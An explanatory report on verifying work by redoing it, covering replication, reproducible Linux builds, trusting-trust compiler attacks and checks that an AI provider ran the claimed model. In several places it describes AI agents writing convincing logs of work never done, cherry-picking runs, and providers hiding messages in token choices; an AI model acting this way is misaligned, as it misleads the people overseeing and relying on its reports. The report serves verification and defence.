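# Re-execution and replication: checking work by redoing it instead of reading its records

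## What does it mean to check work by redoing it?

Re-execution and replication are ways of checking work by doing all or part of it again and comparing the results. Programmers rebuild a program from its source code to see whether they get the same file, economists re-run each other's analyses, and laboratories repeat each other's experiments. The usual alternative is to read records of the work, such as logs, notebooks, transcripts and final reports. Reading takes less effort, and it works fairly well as long as detailed records are hard to fake. AI systems now do a good deal of research and programming, and they can write convincing records of work that nobody did.

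In this report, the worker is the person, organisation or AI system whose work is being checked, and the checker is whoever redoes it. A record is any account of the work that the worker writes or could alter.

Suppose someone asks an AI agent, a language model that can run programs and edit files by itself, to train a model that sorts photographs of crop leaves into healthy and diseased. The agent reports that the trained model scores 91.3% on a test set of 2,000 photographs. Someone checking this result can read the agent's log, run the agent's script again, write a new script, or photograph more leaves.

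### Four ways to check one number

The log contains a line with the figure 0.913. The checker can at least test whether that figure is arithmetically possible. On 2,000 photographs, 91.3% is 1,826 correct answers, but 91.37% would be 1,827.4, which is impossible because the number of correct answers must be whole. Psychologists check reported averages in the same way, using the GRIM test. This catches careless errors, but it can't detect a possible number that an agent invented or a real number that it copied from the wrong place. Copying from the wrong place may well be the more common fault. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) found that about four in five of the unsupported numbers in a sample of AI-written papers did exist in the agents' files but belonged to another experiment, metric or run.

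Re-execution means running the same procedure on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. Here, the checker runs the agent's script again on the same photographs, and so no longer has to take the agent's word for what the script printed. But the agent still supplies the script, the photographs, their labels and the division into training and test sets. If the checker only re-scores the saved model instead of training it afresh, the model file also comes from the agent. A match shows little more than that these materials yield 91.3%. Re-execution is a weak check unless the checker also reads the code, because a script that only prints "91.3%" will pass every time.

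In the best case, the original and repeated outputs are bit-for-bit identical. Training involves random choices, so to repeat them the checker needs the seed, the number that determines them. Even with the same seed, procedure and inputs, runs can differ slightly, a problem known as nondeterminism. Repeating an agent's whole session step by step is called replay, and it can also expose a transcript containing outputs that the commands never produced.

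Reproduction is the equivalent of re-execution for a published study. The checker runs the same analysis on the same data and tries to obtain the reported numbers again. Because the checker compares the results with the text of the report rather than with an earlier output, they may catch a reported figure, such as 91.3%, that came from a different run. If the original code is missing, the checker may have to rebuild the analysis from its description. Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) stress in *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences* that a success shows only that the researchers reported their results precisely. The design may still be confounded, or the researchers may have run many analyses and published the flattering ones. A failure doesn't prove an error in the original either, since the checker may have a slightly different dataset or may have made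 a mistake.

The checker can instead reach the result by a separate route, ignoring the agent's script and writing a new one from the agent's description of the method. This is independent re-derivation. The checker still relies on the agent for the description, and usually for the photographs as well. If the agent's script had a bug, such as counting unreadable photographs as correct answers, a new script will probably not have the same one, so a match shows that the number does not depend on one piece of code. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the bug could be in either script, or the description could have left out a step. Barba (2018), in *Terminologies for Reproducible Research*, recounts that the statistician David Donoho and colleagues objected to rewriting research software from scratch for roughly this reason: when the results disagree, somebody has to compare both versions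 of the code and data in detail anyway.

None of this helps much if the fault is in the photographs. Many plants may appear in several pictures, and pictures of the same plant may have ended up in both the training set and the test set. The model's score then rises when it recognises plants it has already seen. Re-running the script repeats the fault, and so does a new script that divides the photographs the same way.

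Fresh photographs of other plants would expose it. Replication means testing the same claim with new data, so the checker should not expect to get exactly 91.3%. When equally good models are tested on separate fair sets of 2,000 photographs, their scores will be within about 1.7 percentage points of each other 95% of the time. A new score of 90.2% would therefore fit the claim, but 78% would not. The checker still takes the claim and the protocol from the original work, including which crops to photograph and what counts as diseased. A match shows that the claim holds for more than one set of photographs.

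Replication tests the claim but shows very little about whether the agent did the work. An agent could train nothing, write down 91.3% because models of this kind usually score about that, and still have its claim hold up when the checker trains a model on new photographs. Re-execution is a better way to find out what the agent did.

A related idea is robustness, which means that a conclusion holds under other defensible analyses of the same data. A checker might count a missed disease as worse than a false alarm and see whether the agent's model still beats its rival. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), at least five analysts independently reanalysed the original data behind one claim from each of 100 studies. They were given the original question but chose their own analyses.

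### The same words, swapped

Fields use "reproduce" and "replicate" in contradictory ways, so the definitions here won't match all of the literature. They follow *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report by a committee of the US National Academies. The report defines reproducibility as getting consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis, and replicability as getting consistent results across studies of the same question that each collected their own data. According to the report, recomputed results should in many cases agree almost to the bit, while agreement between replications is a matter of degree.

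The first usage goes back to the geophysicist Jon Claerbout at Stanford, who from about 1990 required students to prepare their theses so that a colleague could regenerate the figures with a single command. Barba sorted later authors into three groups. Some, including many political scientists, use "replication" for everything. Others kept Claerbout's sense of "reproducible" and used "replication" for studies with new data. A third group swapped the two words, apparently following a 2009 workshop paper. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main society of computer scientists, adopted the swapped version in 2016 for the badges it puts on papers, then reversed itself in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020).

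Even after the reversal, the terms still don't match exactly. The ACM now calls a computing result "replicated" when another team obtains it with code and materials that they developed completely independently, which is closer to independent re-derivation than to a new experiment. It is safer to ignore the label and ask what the checker reused.

### Why a record counts as evidence

A record supports the statement "the work was done" to the extent that the record is more likely to exist if the work happened than if it did not. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

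odds after seeing the record = odds before × (probability of the record if the work was done ÷ probability of the record if it was not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. The record gives the checker strong evidence when the ratio is 50 and no evidence when it is 1.

The ratio stays high mostly because forging a log takes more work than keeping an honest one. An honest log is a by-product of the run, whereas a forger has to make one. In *Games, Information, and Evidence Production*, Sanchirico (2000) worked out the economics of this for courts, which have to learn facts from people who have reason to lie. In his example, driving carefully costs a driver $10. A judge fines all drivers $13 unless they present a certain kind of evidence, which costs a careful driver $2 to put together and a careless one $14. The careful driver presents the evidence, and the careless driver pays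 the fine because it is less than $14. The judge can therefore tell the two apart without having watched anybody drive, and drivers have a reason to be careful, because care and evidence together cost $12, which is less than the fine.

If forging the evidence cost the careless driver ten cents instead of $14, everyone would present it, the judge would learn nothing from it, and driving carefully would no longer be worth $10. Even at $14, forgery would be worthwhile if the fine were $20. Sanchirico therefore advises courts to weigh the cost of forging a document against what the party stands to gain from it.

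Suppose that an honest training run takes 100 hours on one graphics chip. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) puts the median rental price for H100-generation chips at $1.60 an hour in November 2026, so the run costs $160. Suppose also that a skilled engineer needs a day to forge the log by hand, with believable noise in the training curve and consistent timestamps. That day of work costs more than the run, so even an unscrupulous engineer would rather do the run. A language model can write the forged log for far less. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists a price of $40 per million output tokens (the word fragments in which such models write) for one of the strongest public models. At that price, a 2,000-token log costs eight cents, one two-thousandth of the cost of the honest run.

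To see what this does to the checker, assume odds of 4 to 1 beforehand that the agent really trained the model, and assume that honest agents leave a convincing log 95% of the time. The remaining figure, the share of work-skipping agents that produce a convincing log anyway, is a guess in both rows:

| Cost of forging the log | Skippers with a convincing log | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the work was done |
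|---|---|---|---|
| More than the honest run | 2% | 47.5 | from 80% to 99.5% |
| Eight cents | 90% | 1.06 | from 80% to 81% |

In the second row the checker has read the whole log and gained one percentage point.

In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) tested whether people and AI models could tell 200 real photographs from 1,200 AI-generated counterparts. The photographs were of the kind people submit in civil disputes, such as pictures of dented cars and spoiled food. The 136 lay participants judged 64.8% correctly, but did no better than chance on images from the two best generators. Four AI models never mistook a real photograph for a fake, but on average they detected only 5.9% of the fakes from one of those two generators. They therefore accepted 94.1% of these fakes as real, almost the same as the 100% they accepted of the real photographs (a ratio of 1.06).

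Sanchirico and Triantis (2008), in *Evidentiary Arbitrage*, could still assume that fabricated evidence costs more to produce than truthful evidence. Expense departments can no longer assume this. According to PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026), AI-generated receipts rose from none of the fraudulent documents flagged on the expense platform AppZen in March 2025 to 70.8% by mid-May 2026. These figures cover only the fakes AppZen caught, so they don't show how many it missed. PYMNTS describes checking the receipt against the card transaction, which remains useful however cheap fake images become, because the bank keeps that data and the employee cannot edit it. The cloud provider's bill is a rough equivalent for the leaf-sorting agent, though a bill for 100 hours shows only that somebody rented a chip, not what they computed on it.

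Honest workers also lose out, because once a convincing log costs only cents to produce, an honest agent's log no longer clears it of suspicion. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes institutions that drift towards suspicion by default for this reason, which makes things harder for people whose documents are real.

### What redoing bypasses

A checker who redoes the work doesn't have to rely on the worker's account of it. Suppose the agent never trained anything and made up a score between 86.0% and 95.9%. That range holds a hundred values in steps of a tenth of a point, so when the checker runs the script for the first time, the result has about a one in a hundred chance of matching the invented score. If honest results match 95% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 95, and the agent can't lower it by writing a more convincing log. If training runs vary by half a point either way,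 however, the checker has to accept eleven of the hundred values, and the ratio falls below 9.

The calculation assumes that the agent lies only in its log. But the checker still starts from code, data or a protocol that the worker supplied, and a dishonest or careless worker can introduce a fault there that re-running will reproduce. For example, one extra line of code can copy the test photographs into the training set. An agent can also train forty models, keep the one that scored best by luck, and hand over the script and seed for that one.

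Whichever way a checker redoes the work, they still take something from the worker. In re-execution, they take nearly everything except the output. In an independent re-derivation, they take the description and usually the data, and in a replication, they take the claim and the protocol. They can also depend on the worker in less obvious ways, even when checking a simple script. If the agent hands over a finished program with its source code, a checker who reads the source and runs the program is also trusting that the program was built from that source.

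## How does rebuilding software show that a program matches its source code?

Programmers write source code, which people can read. A program called a compiler translates the source into machine instructions, and most people install only the translated file, which is very hard to read. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to developers of the Linux system Debian, Levsen (2026) pointed out that nobody really knows how well the installed file matches the source, not even the people who compile it.

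A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the program matches its source code. The publisher signs after compiling, so if someone tampers with the program during compilation, the publisher signs the tampered version. A build log can't prove the match either, because an intruder who controls the build machine can also edit its log.

The checker can instead compile the source again. If the same source and tools always produce the same file, any difference from the published program needs an explanation.

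### Compiling it again somewhere else

Levsen uses the definition that a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and build instructions can recreate a bit-for-bit identical program.

The publisher first has to specify exactly which source code to build. F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android apps, names a commit for every release, which is a saved state of the project's files. The safest way to name a commit is by its hash, because a developer can quietly move a version label such as "v2.1" to other code. The hash is a short string calculated from the commit's contents, so changing even one bit gives a different hash.

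The publisher also has to specify the tools used in the build. When Debian compiles a package, its build machine writes a file listing the exact version of every package installed on it. The checker fetches those versions from an archive, installs them on a clean system, runs the same build instructions and compares the hash of the result with the hash of the published file. The checker doesn't have to trust the publisher's record of the versions, because if it lists the wrong compiler version, the rebuilt file will probably differ and the check will fail.

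Repeating the build on the same machine would show little, since an intruder there could tamper with both builds. If each of three build machines has a 1% chance of being under an intruder's control, and those chances are independent, the chance that all three are compromised is one in a million. Having different owners for the machines helps keep those chances independent. Levsen, who works on Debian's main rebuilding service, asks other people to set up their own so that users don't have to rely on him alone.

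Users can also make installation depend on a successful rebuild. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates much of this work, described a demonstration for Debian in its June report. The software installs a package only if two independent rebuilding services provide signed confirmation that they obtained the same file.

### Why honest builds differ

Two people who compile the same source often get different files although neither has done anything wrong. These are the usual causes:

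| What varies | How it changes the program | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Tools write the date and time of the build into the file | Give the tools a fixed date through SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH |
| File paths | The compiler stores the location of the source, such as /home/anna/app or /build/app | Build in a fixed folder, or have the compiler shorten the path |
| File order | Disks list the files in a folder in no guaranteed order, and tools pack them in the order listed | Sort the list first |
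| Locale | Language and region settings change alphabetical order and the format of dates | Use the same plain setting everywhere |
| Parallelism | Several jobs run at once, and a tool joins their results in the order in which they finish | Join them in a fixed order, or run one job at a time |

SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH is a setting that holds a date as the number of seconds since the start of 1970. The person building the program normally sets it to the date of the last change to the source, and tools that support the setting write that date instead of the current one. With a value of 1767225600, for example, they write midnight UTC on 1 January 2026, whenever the build happens. Each tool has to support the setting separately. The April 2026 report from Reproducible Builds lists a patch to add support to one more part of binutils, a basic set of tools for putting compiled programs together.

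Levsen's slide on common causes of unreproducible builds lists timestamps six times, build paths twice and "all the rest" once. Dates cause a smaller share of failures in some collections. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann attributed about 15% of the failures in a very large collection of Linux packages to embedded build dates (*Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, 2025).

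Some programs include random data on purpose. Certain Rust programs contain a random number chosen during compilation, which is supposed to stay secret so that attackers can't slow the program down with specially chosen inputs. The developer kpcyrd pointed out that this makes little sense for a program that people download already compiled, because anyone can read the number in the published file.

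Developers track down such causes with diffoscope, a tool that unpacks two files layer by layer and shows where they differ. They also test builds on disorderfs, a file system that deliberately varies details such as the order of files, so that they find out early if a build depends on those details.

### Who rebuilds, and how often the files match

Much of the rebuilding for Linux runs on rebuilderd, a program that kpcyrd began in 2019. It monitors a distribution's official packages, rebuilds them and compares the results. (A distribution is a complete collection of Linux software, compiled and maintained for users.) Levsen counted about five installations of rebuilderd for Arch Linux, one for Fedora and five or six for Debian, including the public service reproduce.debian.net.

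In May 2026, that service could reproduce 97.2% of the packages for ordinary PC processors in "forky", the next version of Debian. The packages it could not reproduce came from 512 pieces of source code. On some less common processors, the rate was about 91%. Among security updates for the current version, it was 82.7%, though the failures came from only 15 pieces of source code.

Debian has recommended reproducible packages since 2017 and began enforcing this in May 2026. Gevers (2026), in *bits from the release team*, announced that new packages can no longer enter "testing", the collection that becomes the next release, unless the rebuilding service can reproduce them. Debian also blocks updates to packages that used to be reproducible and no longer are. Older packages that were never reproducible can stay for now, and maintainers can apply for an exception.

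Debian also has a stress test, which varies the build conditions to find weaknesses. Its results are slightly lower, at 95.4% for forky on the same processors. Some developers regard the other service as the easy test because it recreates the original build conditions as closely as it can. Gevers replied in a follow-up message that that service tests what matters to users, which is whether anyone can reproduce the programs they actually run.

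The developers of the Go programming language also run a nightly job that rebuilds their published compilers from source and posts the results. The Linux distribution NixOS is based on Nix, a system that identifies every build input by its hash. Malka and colleagues rebuilt Nix packages from 2017 to 2023 and got identical files for 69% to 91% of them, with the rate rising over time. In later work, they found a rate of up to 93% for 2024.

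Rates are far lower where nobody has made a sustained effort. In *No Snake Oil*, which Reproducible Builds summarised in July 2026, Dietrich, Sun and colleagues studied 12,180 popular releases from PyPI, the main public archive of packages for Python, the language most AI researchers use. Two automatic rebuilding tools produced identical files for only 15.4% and 19.1% of their rebuilds. Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, did even worse. According to the February 2026 report from Reproducible Builds, Solarin tried 2,000 public projects that included instructions for building a Docker image, and only 56% of them could be built. Of those, 2.7% came out identical at first, and about 21% did after changes to the build settings.

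These figures measure how much software people can check by rebuilding it, not how much has been tampered with. For most PyPI packages, a mismatch is currently very little evidence of tampering.

Dietrich and colleagues tried a looser comparison, which converts both files to a standard form before comparing them. It accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the checker has to trust the rules for which differences count as harmless, and an attacker would look for a harmful change that those rules allow.

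### Old software stops building

A successful rebuild now doesn't guarantee a successful one later. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) studied 18,904 app versions, published between 2018 and 2026, that F-Droid had at some point rebuilt with identical results. F-Droid keeps no explicit record of which Debian version it used for each app, so the researchers inferred it from the publication dates and recreated four generations of the build system.

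They built 15,831 of the versions, or 83.7%. Of these, 94% were still identical to the original, so a checker today could confirm about 79% of the whole sample. Roughly three-quarters of the failed builds lacked a dependency, a component made by somebody else, because it was no longer available. In another 10%, the app's own source code was no longer available. Older versions failed to build more often, but age made little difference to whether the successful builds matched the original.

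The researchers also looked closely at 20 of the mismatches. In one, from the note-taking app Joplin, the rebuild had probably fetched a different version of a zip library. In others, a different version of the Java compiler had added small pieces of code. A real attack could also look like added code, so someone who first rebuilds a program years after its release may struggle to tell whether a mismatch comes from tampering or from changes in tools and libraries. It is much better to rebuild at publication, as F-Droid now does for most apps, and to keep the result.

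The checking tools can change as well. F-Droid retested much of its older collection in 2021, and every app from before 2018 failed. Nanni and colleagues suspect that an update to the verification software caused some of those failures.

This decay is not inevitable. *Nix* (2026), a paper on that system's strengths and weaknesses, cites an experiment in which Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann could recreate 99.99% of the build environments for more than seven million packages from 200 past states of the Nix collection. The most common obstacle in the F-Droid study therefore hardly arises there. The figure doesn't show how many of the finished programs would match, because a build environment contains only the tools and components used to build them.

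### SolarWinds and xz

Whether a rebuild would expose an attack depends on where the attacker got in. In 2020, investigators found that intruders had broken into SolarWinds, an American company whose Orion software many large organisations use to manage their networks. The intruders had placed a program on the company's build server that swapped one source file for a version with a back door when a compilation of Orion began, then put the original back afterwards. The source code in the company's archive looked fine throughout, and SolarWinds signed the compiled software and sent it out as an ordinary update, which up to 18,000 customers installed.

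In *What's missing to have reproducible builds on PyPI*, Cannon (2026) cites SolarWinds as evidence that rebuilding has a real benefit. A second build on a machine the intruders had not reached would have lacked the back door, so its hash would have differed from that of the compromised build. SolarWinds would probably have had to run the second build itself, because the source code for its Orion software is not public. Its builds would also have needed to match when nothing was wrong. Otherwise, the difference would have looked like a harmless one, such as a changed timestamp.

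The 2024 attack on xz entered at an earlier stage. Nearly every Linux system includes xz, a small set of tools for compressing files. Someone using the name Jia Tan had contributed to the project for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. This person hid malicious code in files that looked like test data and published them in the project's repository, where its source code is shared. Jia Tan added a script to extract the code and build it into the program, but only in the release archive, the package of source code that Linux distributions download and compile. On some systems, the resulting back door would have let its owner run commands remotely. Andres Freund, a software engineer, found it because logging in to a test machine was taking half a second longer than it should.

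Rebuilding from that release archive reproduces the back door, so the hashes match. Debian's rebuilding service would not have detected the back door, because the service starts from the same source package that Debian used. A build from the repository would not have contained the back door, because the script wasn't there, and comparing the two builds would have exposed the problem.

Release archives often differ from repositories for innocent reasons, and it isn't always clear which commit a release came from. Li, Jiang and colleagues studied this problem in 2,984 PyPI packages in *VCAligner*, another paper in the July report from Reproducible Builds. Matching releases to commits by version label appeared to work for 85% of the packages. For the rest, auditors would have had to search more than 10.3 million commits. Matching by file contents instead reduced that number to under 65,000.

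Even a match with the repository would not help if the attacker had put the whole back door there, because someone would still have to read the code to find it. Levsen likewise says that insecure software stays insecure even when people can build it reproducibly.

### A compiler that infects itself

All the rebuilders may also be using the same bad tool. Suppose three independent machines use the same compiler, and there is a one in a thousand chance that somebody has corrupted it. The chance that all three produce the same bad file is then at least one in a thousand, rather than the one in a million calculated earlier.

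*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) traces the best-known attack of this kind to a 1974 security evaluation by Paul Karger and Roger Schell. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, made it famous in a 1984 lecture. The attack works because a compiler is usually written in the language it compiles, so people use the existing version to compile the next one.

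The attacker adds two pieces of code to the compiler. One recognises the program that handles logins and inserts a secret password into it. The other recognises the compiler's own source code and inserts both pieces again. The attacker compiles this altered version once and then removes the additions from the source. The source code of both the login program and the compiler is then clean, but anyone who compiles the clean compiler source with the corrupted compiler gets another corrupted compiler.

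An ordinary rebuild can't detect a back door that the published compiler inserts. Everyone who follows the published instructions uses that compiler, so they get a file identical to the published one, with the same back door.

Wheeler's answer is diverse double-compiling, an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in a few sentences in 1998. Call the suspect compiler A and its published source code s. The checker also needs a different compiler, T, that can compile s. In the simplest case, where A was supposedly made by compiling s with an earlier copy of itself, the procedure is:

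1. Compile s with T. Call the result B.
2. Compile s with B. Call the result C.
3. Check whether C is bit-for-bit identical to A.

B will normally differ from A, even if nobody has tampered with T or A, because the two compilers translate the same source into different machine instructions. But if T translates correctly, B does what s specifies, and so does an untampered A. B and A should therefore produce the same file when they compile the same source. Compiling s with an untampered A gives A again, so compiling s with B should also give A.

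If A is corrupted and T doesn't contain the same trick, B is clean. C is then also clean, so it differs from A, which still contains the hidden code.

Often an older compiler with somewhat different source produced A. The checker then uses the older compiler's source in step 1 and A's source in step 2. Wheeler wrote a formal proof that covers this case and tried the method on four compilers. One was GCC, a large and widely used compiler, and another was a small compiler containing a deliberate attack, which the method detected.

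The proof assumes, among other things, that T compiles the source correctly and contains no attack that affects that source in the same way. T can be slow and produce slow programs, since the checker uses it only once, and it can even contain malicious code aimed at other programs. This makes things difficult for the attacker, because T could be almost any compiler capable of the job, including one older than the attack.

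The checker also has to trust the computer and the program that compares the files, since a corrupted operating system could fake a match. The compiler's source must specify its output completely, so that the same input always gives the same file. If the output depends on the time of day, or on a detail that the programming language leaves open, a compiler that matches its source can still fail the test. Wheeler had this sort of trouble with the small C compiler tcc, because of a bug in the handling of 8-bit numbers and a problem with how it stored certain constants.

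He therefore recommends first repeating the original build in the ordinary way. If that doesn't reproduce A, a mismatch in the full procedure can't be blamed on an attack. He found that this check often fails, for example because organisations haven't recorded enough about how they compiled their own software.

A match shows that A corresponds to s, but s might still contain a back door in plain view.

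A suitable T can also be hard to find, because large compilers use features that few others support. The February report from Reproducible Builds describes a master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau that proposes starting from something much simpler, the shell, which interprets typed commands on Unix-like systems. Huberdeau's compiler, pnut, can build itself and then tcc from readable source code, using any shell that follows the POSIX standard. Different developers have written several such shells, so a checker can repeat the process with more than one, and an attacker would have to corrupt every shell the checker might choose.

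## Can an AI model's output be checked by running the model again?

A trained language model consists of a program and billions of numbers called weights. It therefore seems possible to check its output the way Debian checks packages, by running the same model on the same prompt and comparing the results. The worker is usually a provider, a company that runs the model on its own computers and sends customers the text.

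Customers can't see what the provider ran. To save money, it may have stored the weights with fewer digits, which is called quantisation and can make answers worse. It may have added hidden instructions to the prompt, or it may have a bug. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug at Anthropic that went unnoticed for weeks. The bug kept the most likely next word from being chosen, and some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

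Unfortunately, even an honest provider with no bugs often can't produce the same text twice.

### Why the same prompt gives different text

A language model writes one token, or word fragment, at a time. It calculates a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary at each position. The software then picks a token at random, favouring those with high logits. A setting called temperature controls how random this choice is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest logit, so repeated runs ought to give identical output.

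In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open model, Qwen3-235B, 1,000 times at temperature 0. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed at Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

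The differences come from rounding. Computers store these numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 gives 1,250 instead of 1,253.4. Because each addition is rounded, the result of a long sum can depend on the order of the additions. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ is 0 because the first addition rounds away the 0.1, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) is 0.1.

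Models run on graphics chips (GPUs), which divide these sums among many small processors. The order of the additions usually changes because of the batch size, the number of requests that the provider processes together. When there are few requests, the software splits each sum among several processors so that none sit idle, and when there are many, one processor can do a whole sum. As a result, a customer's answer can depend on how busy the service was. A common explanation had been that the processors finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two tables of numbers 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical every time.

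*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the type or number of GPUs can also change a model's answers, even without random sampling. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) found differences of 1% to 5% in a model's internal values between two versions of Nvidia's GPU software.

Rounding rarely changes which token scores highest, because it can do so only when two tokens are almost tied. But every later token depends on the earlier ones, so a single change can alter the rest of the text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time and then again mixed with other requests. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and hardly any matched immediately after it. Someone who compares only the two finished texts could easily mistake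 the effect of one harmless rounding error for a different model.

### Making the model repeat itself exactly

One solution is to use batch-invariant kernels. Kernels are the small programs that do the arithmetic on a GPU, and batch-invariant ones add the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. For instance, one step of the calculation sums over all the earlier tokens in the text. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 tokens into four groups of 250 to spread the work across four processors. A batch-invariant kernel always uses groups of 256, so it divides the same tokens into three full groups and one of 232. With these kernels, all 1,000 of the Feynman answers were identical.

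The kernels that make output repeatable are slower. Thinking Machines Lab needed 42 seconds for a set of 1,000 short answers that normally took 26, though it had not put much effort into speed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a widely used program for running models, adopted these kernels. Gond and colleagues found that SGLang's deterministic mode produced 24% to 36% fewer tokens per second on large jobs. The loss was greater when only one customer needed repeatable output, because every request in the batch had to use the slow kernels. With eleven requests running, the total speed fell from 931 tokens per second to 415.

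Their own system, LLM-42, generates text with the ordinary fast kernels and then replays it in windows of a fixed number of tokens. Most kernels change the order of their additions only when the size of the input changes, so a replay of fixed size always rounds the same way. Suppose the fast kernels produce three tokens and the replay matches the first but not the second. The system keeps the first token, takes the second from the replay, discards the third and continues from there. Customers receive only tokens that the replay has confirmed. In the test with eleven requests, LLM-42 reached 911 tokens per second. Even when every request needed repeatable output, it recomputed at most 11% of the tokens.

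Better engineering may remove most of the slowdown. According to Cankaya, the Chinese company DeepSeek reports minimal overhead from the batch-invariant kernels it wrote for its V4 models.

Neither method guarantees a match if the checker has a different kind of GPU. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) partly addresses this with kernels whose results for the linear layers, one major part of the model, are bit-for-bit identical on three generations of Nvidia GPUs.

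Cankaya keeps the fast kernels and has the provider record the conditions of the run instead. The checker needs to know the type of GPU, the exact weights, how the provider divided the model among GPUs, the software versions, and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size changes from step to step, so the provider has to record one extra whole number per step. When Cankaya fixed these conditions, repeated runs of unmodified software were identical, except with certain kernels for quantised models that add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Such operations are more common in training, which the experiments didn't cover.

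The checker doesn't need the same GPU. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates every rounding step of several Nvidia GPUs. In one test on part of a small model, all 71 million intermediate values matched those from the real hardware.

Requiring an exact match is worth some effort if the provider may be dishonest, because the provider can exploit any small differences the checker accepts, for example by hiding a message in the choice between nearly tied tokens. Cankaya mainly considers treaties between rival countries, where someone might well try this.

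### Token-DiFR: accepting small differences

Most customers have more ordinary worries, and their providers may use several kinds of GPU without recording the batch size. Karvonen and colleagues designed Token-DiFR for this situation. (DiFR stands for "divergence from reference".)

The method relies on how software chooses tokens at random. Many programs draw a random number for each candidate token from the Gumbel distribution, multiply it by the temperature, add the result to the token's logit and pick the token with the highest total. Each token is then picked with the probability the model gives it at that temperature. The program generates the random numbers from a seed, so a checker who knows the seed can recreate them exactly.

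The checker runs the prompt and the provider's text through a trusted copy of the model, which gives the logits at every position, and then adds the same noise. Suppose the temperature is 1 and there are only two candidates:

| Token | Logit | Noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5.0 | 0.2 | 5.2 |
| B | 4.8 | 0.9 | 5.7 |

The checker's copy picks B. The score for this position is the margin:

margin = highest total − total of the token the provider sent

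The margin is 0 if the provider sent B and 5.7 − 5.2 = 0.5 if it sent A. A would look normal to a checker without the seed, since it has the higher logit and a 55% chance of being picked, but a checker with the seed can tell that an honest provider could have picked A only if its rounding errors had shifted the difference between the two totals by more than 0.5.

Errors that large occasionally happen, so one token proves little. The checker caps very large margins, averages the margins over hundreds or thousands of tokens, and compares the result with averages from runs known to be honest. One changed token doesn't spoil the comparison, because the checker calculates each margin from the text the provider actually sent up to that point.

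Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, on 2,000 prompts with answers of up to 512 tokens. For the honest runs they used two kinds of GPU and different software. They then introduced faults by cutting the weights from 16 bits to 4, storing the model's working memory in 8 bits, raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 or using the wrong seed. They also simulated a bug that, 1% of the time, ignored the logits and chose at random among the top few tokens.

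They report that over 98% of tokens match between an honest provider and the checker, although the rate was 97% in one honest setup for the largest model. Runs with 4-bit models or the wrong seed also matched on most tokens, because at many positions one token is so likely that almost any run will pick it. The rate was 92% to 93% with the 4-bit models and 76% to 85% with the wrong seed. The margins separate the cases better. For Llama, the average margin was close to zero in honest runs, 0.04 with 4-bit weights and 0.51 with the wrong seed.

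The researchers measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen faulty batch of tokens scores worse than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUC for 4-bit weights was 0.53 with one token, 0.98 with 100 and 0.9993 with 300. When false alarms were limited to 1% of honest batches, detection was imperfect at 300 tokens but perfect at 1,000.

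Small faults were harder to find when the honest runs came from mixed hardware, because the range of normal scores was wider. On the same model, the average margin could not reliably reveal the change in temperature, even with 10,000 tokens, and it missed the bug when the random choice was between the top two tokens. Both faults could be detected within a few thousand tokens when the provider and the checker used the same hardware and software. Giving more weight to rare large margins also exposed the bug.

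The checker also has to decide which differences count as honest. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, one popular program for running models differed from the others about as much as the 8-bit fault did, so the researchers left it out of the main honest group. The looser comparison of Python packages required the same sort of judgement.

A simpler test measures only how likely the provider's tokens are under the claimed model, without using a seed. A dishonest provider can beat it by running a quantised model and lowering the temperature until the average likelihood looks right. When the researchers tried this, Token-DiFR still detected the quantised models.

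At temperature 0 there is no noise, so the checker doesn't need a seed. Karvonen and colleagues used this to test five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B in November 2025. Groq's output was close to that of the full 16-bit model, and Silicon Flow's fitted the 8-bit version it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. That doesn't show that their service was worse, since Cerebras and DeepInfra were using an older conversation format, which probably explains much of the difference. A provider could cheat this test by running the proper model only for requests at temperature 0.

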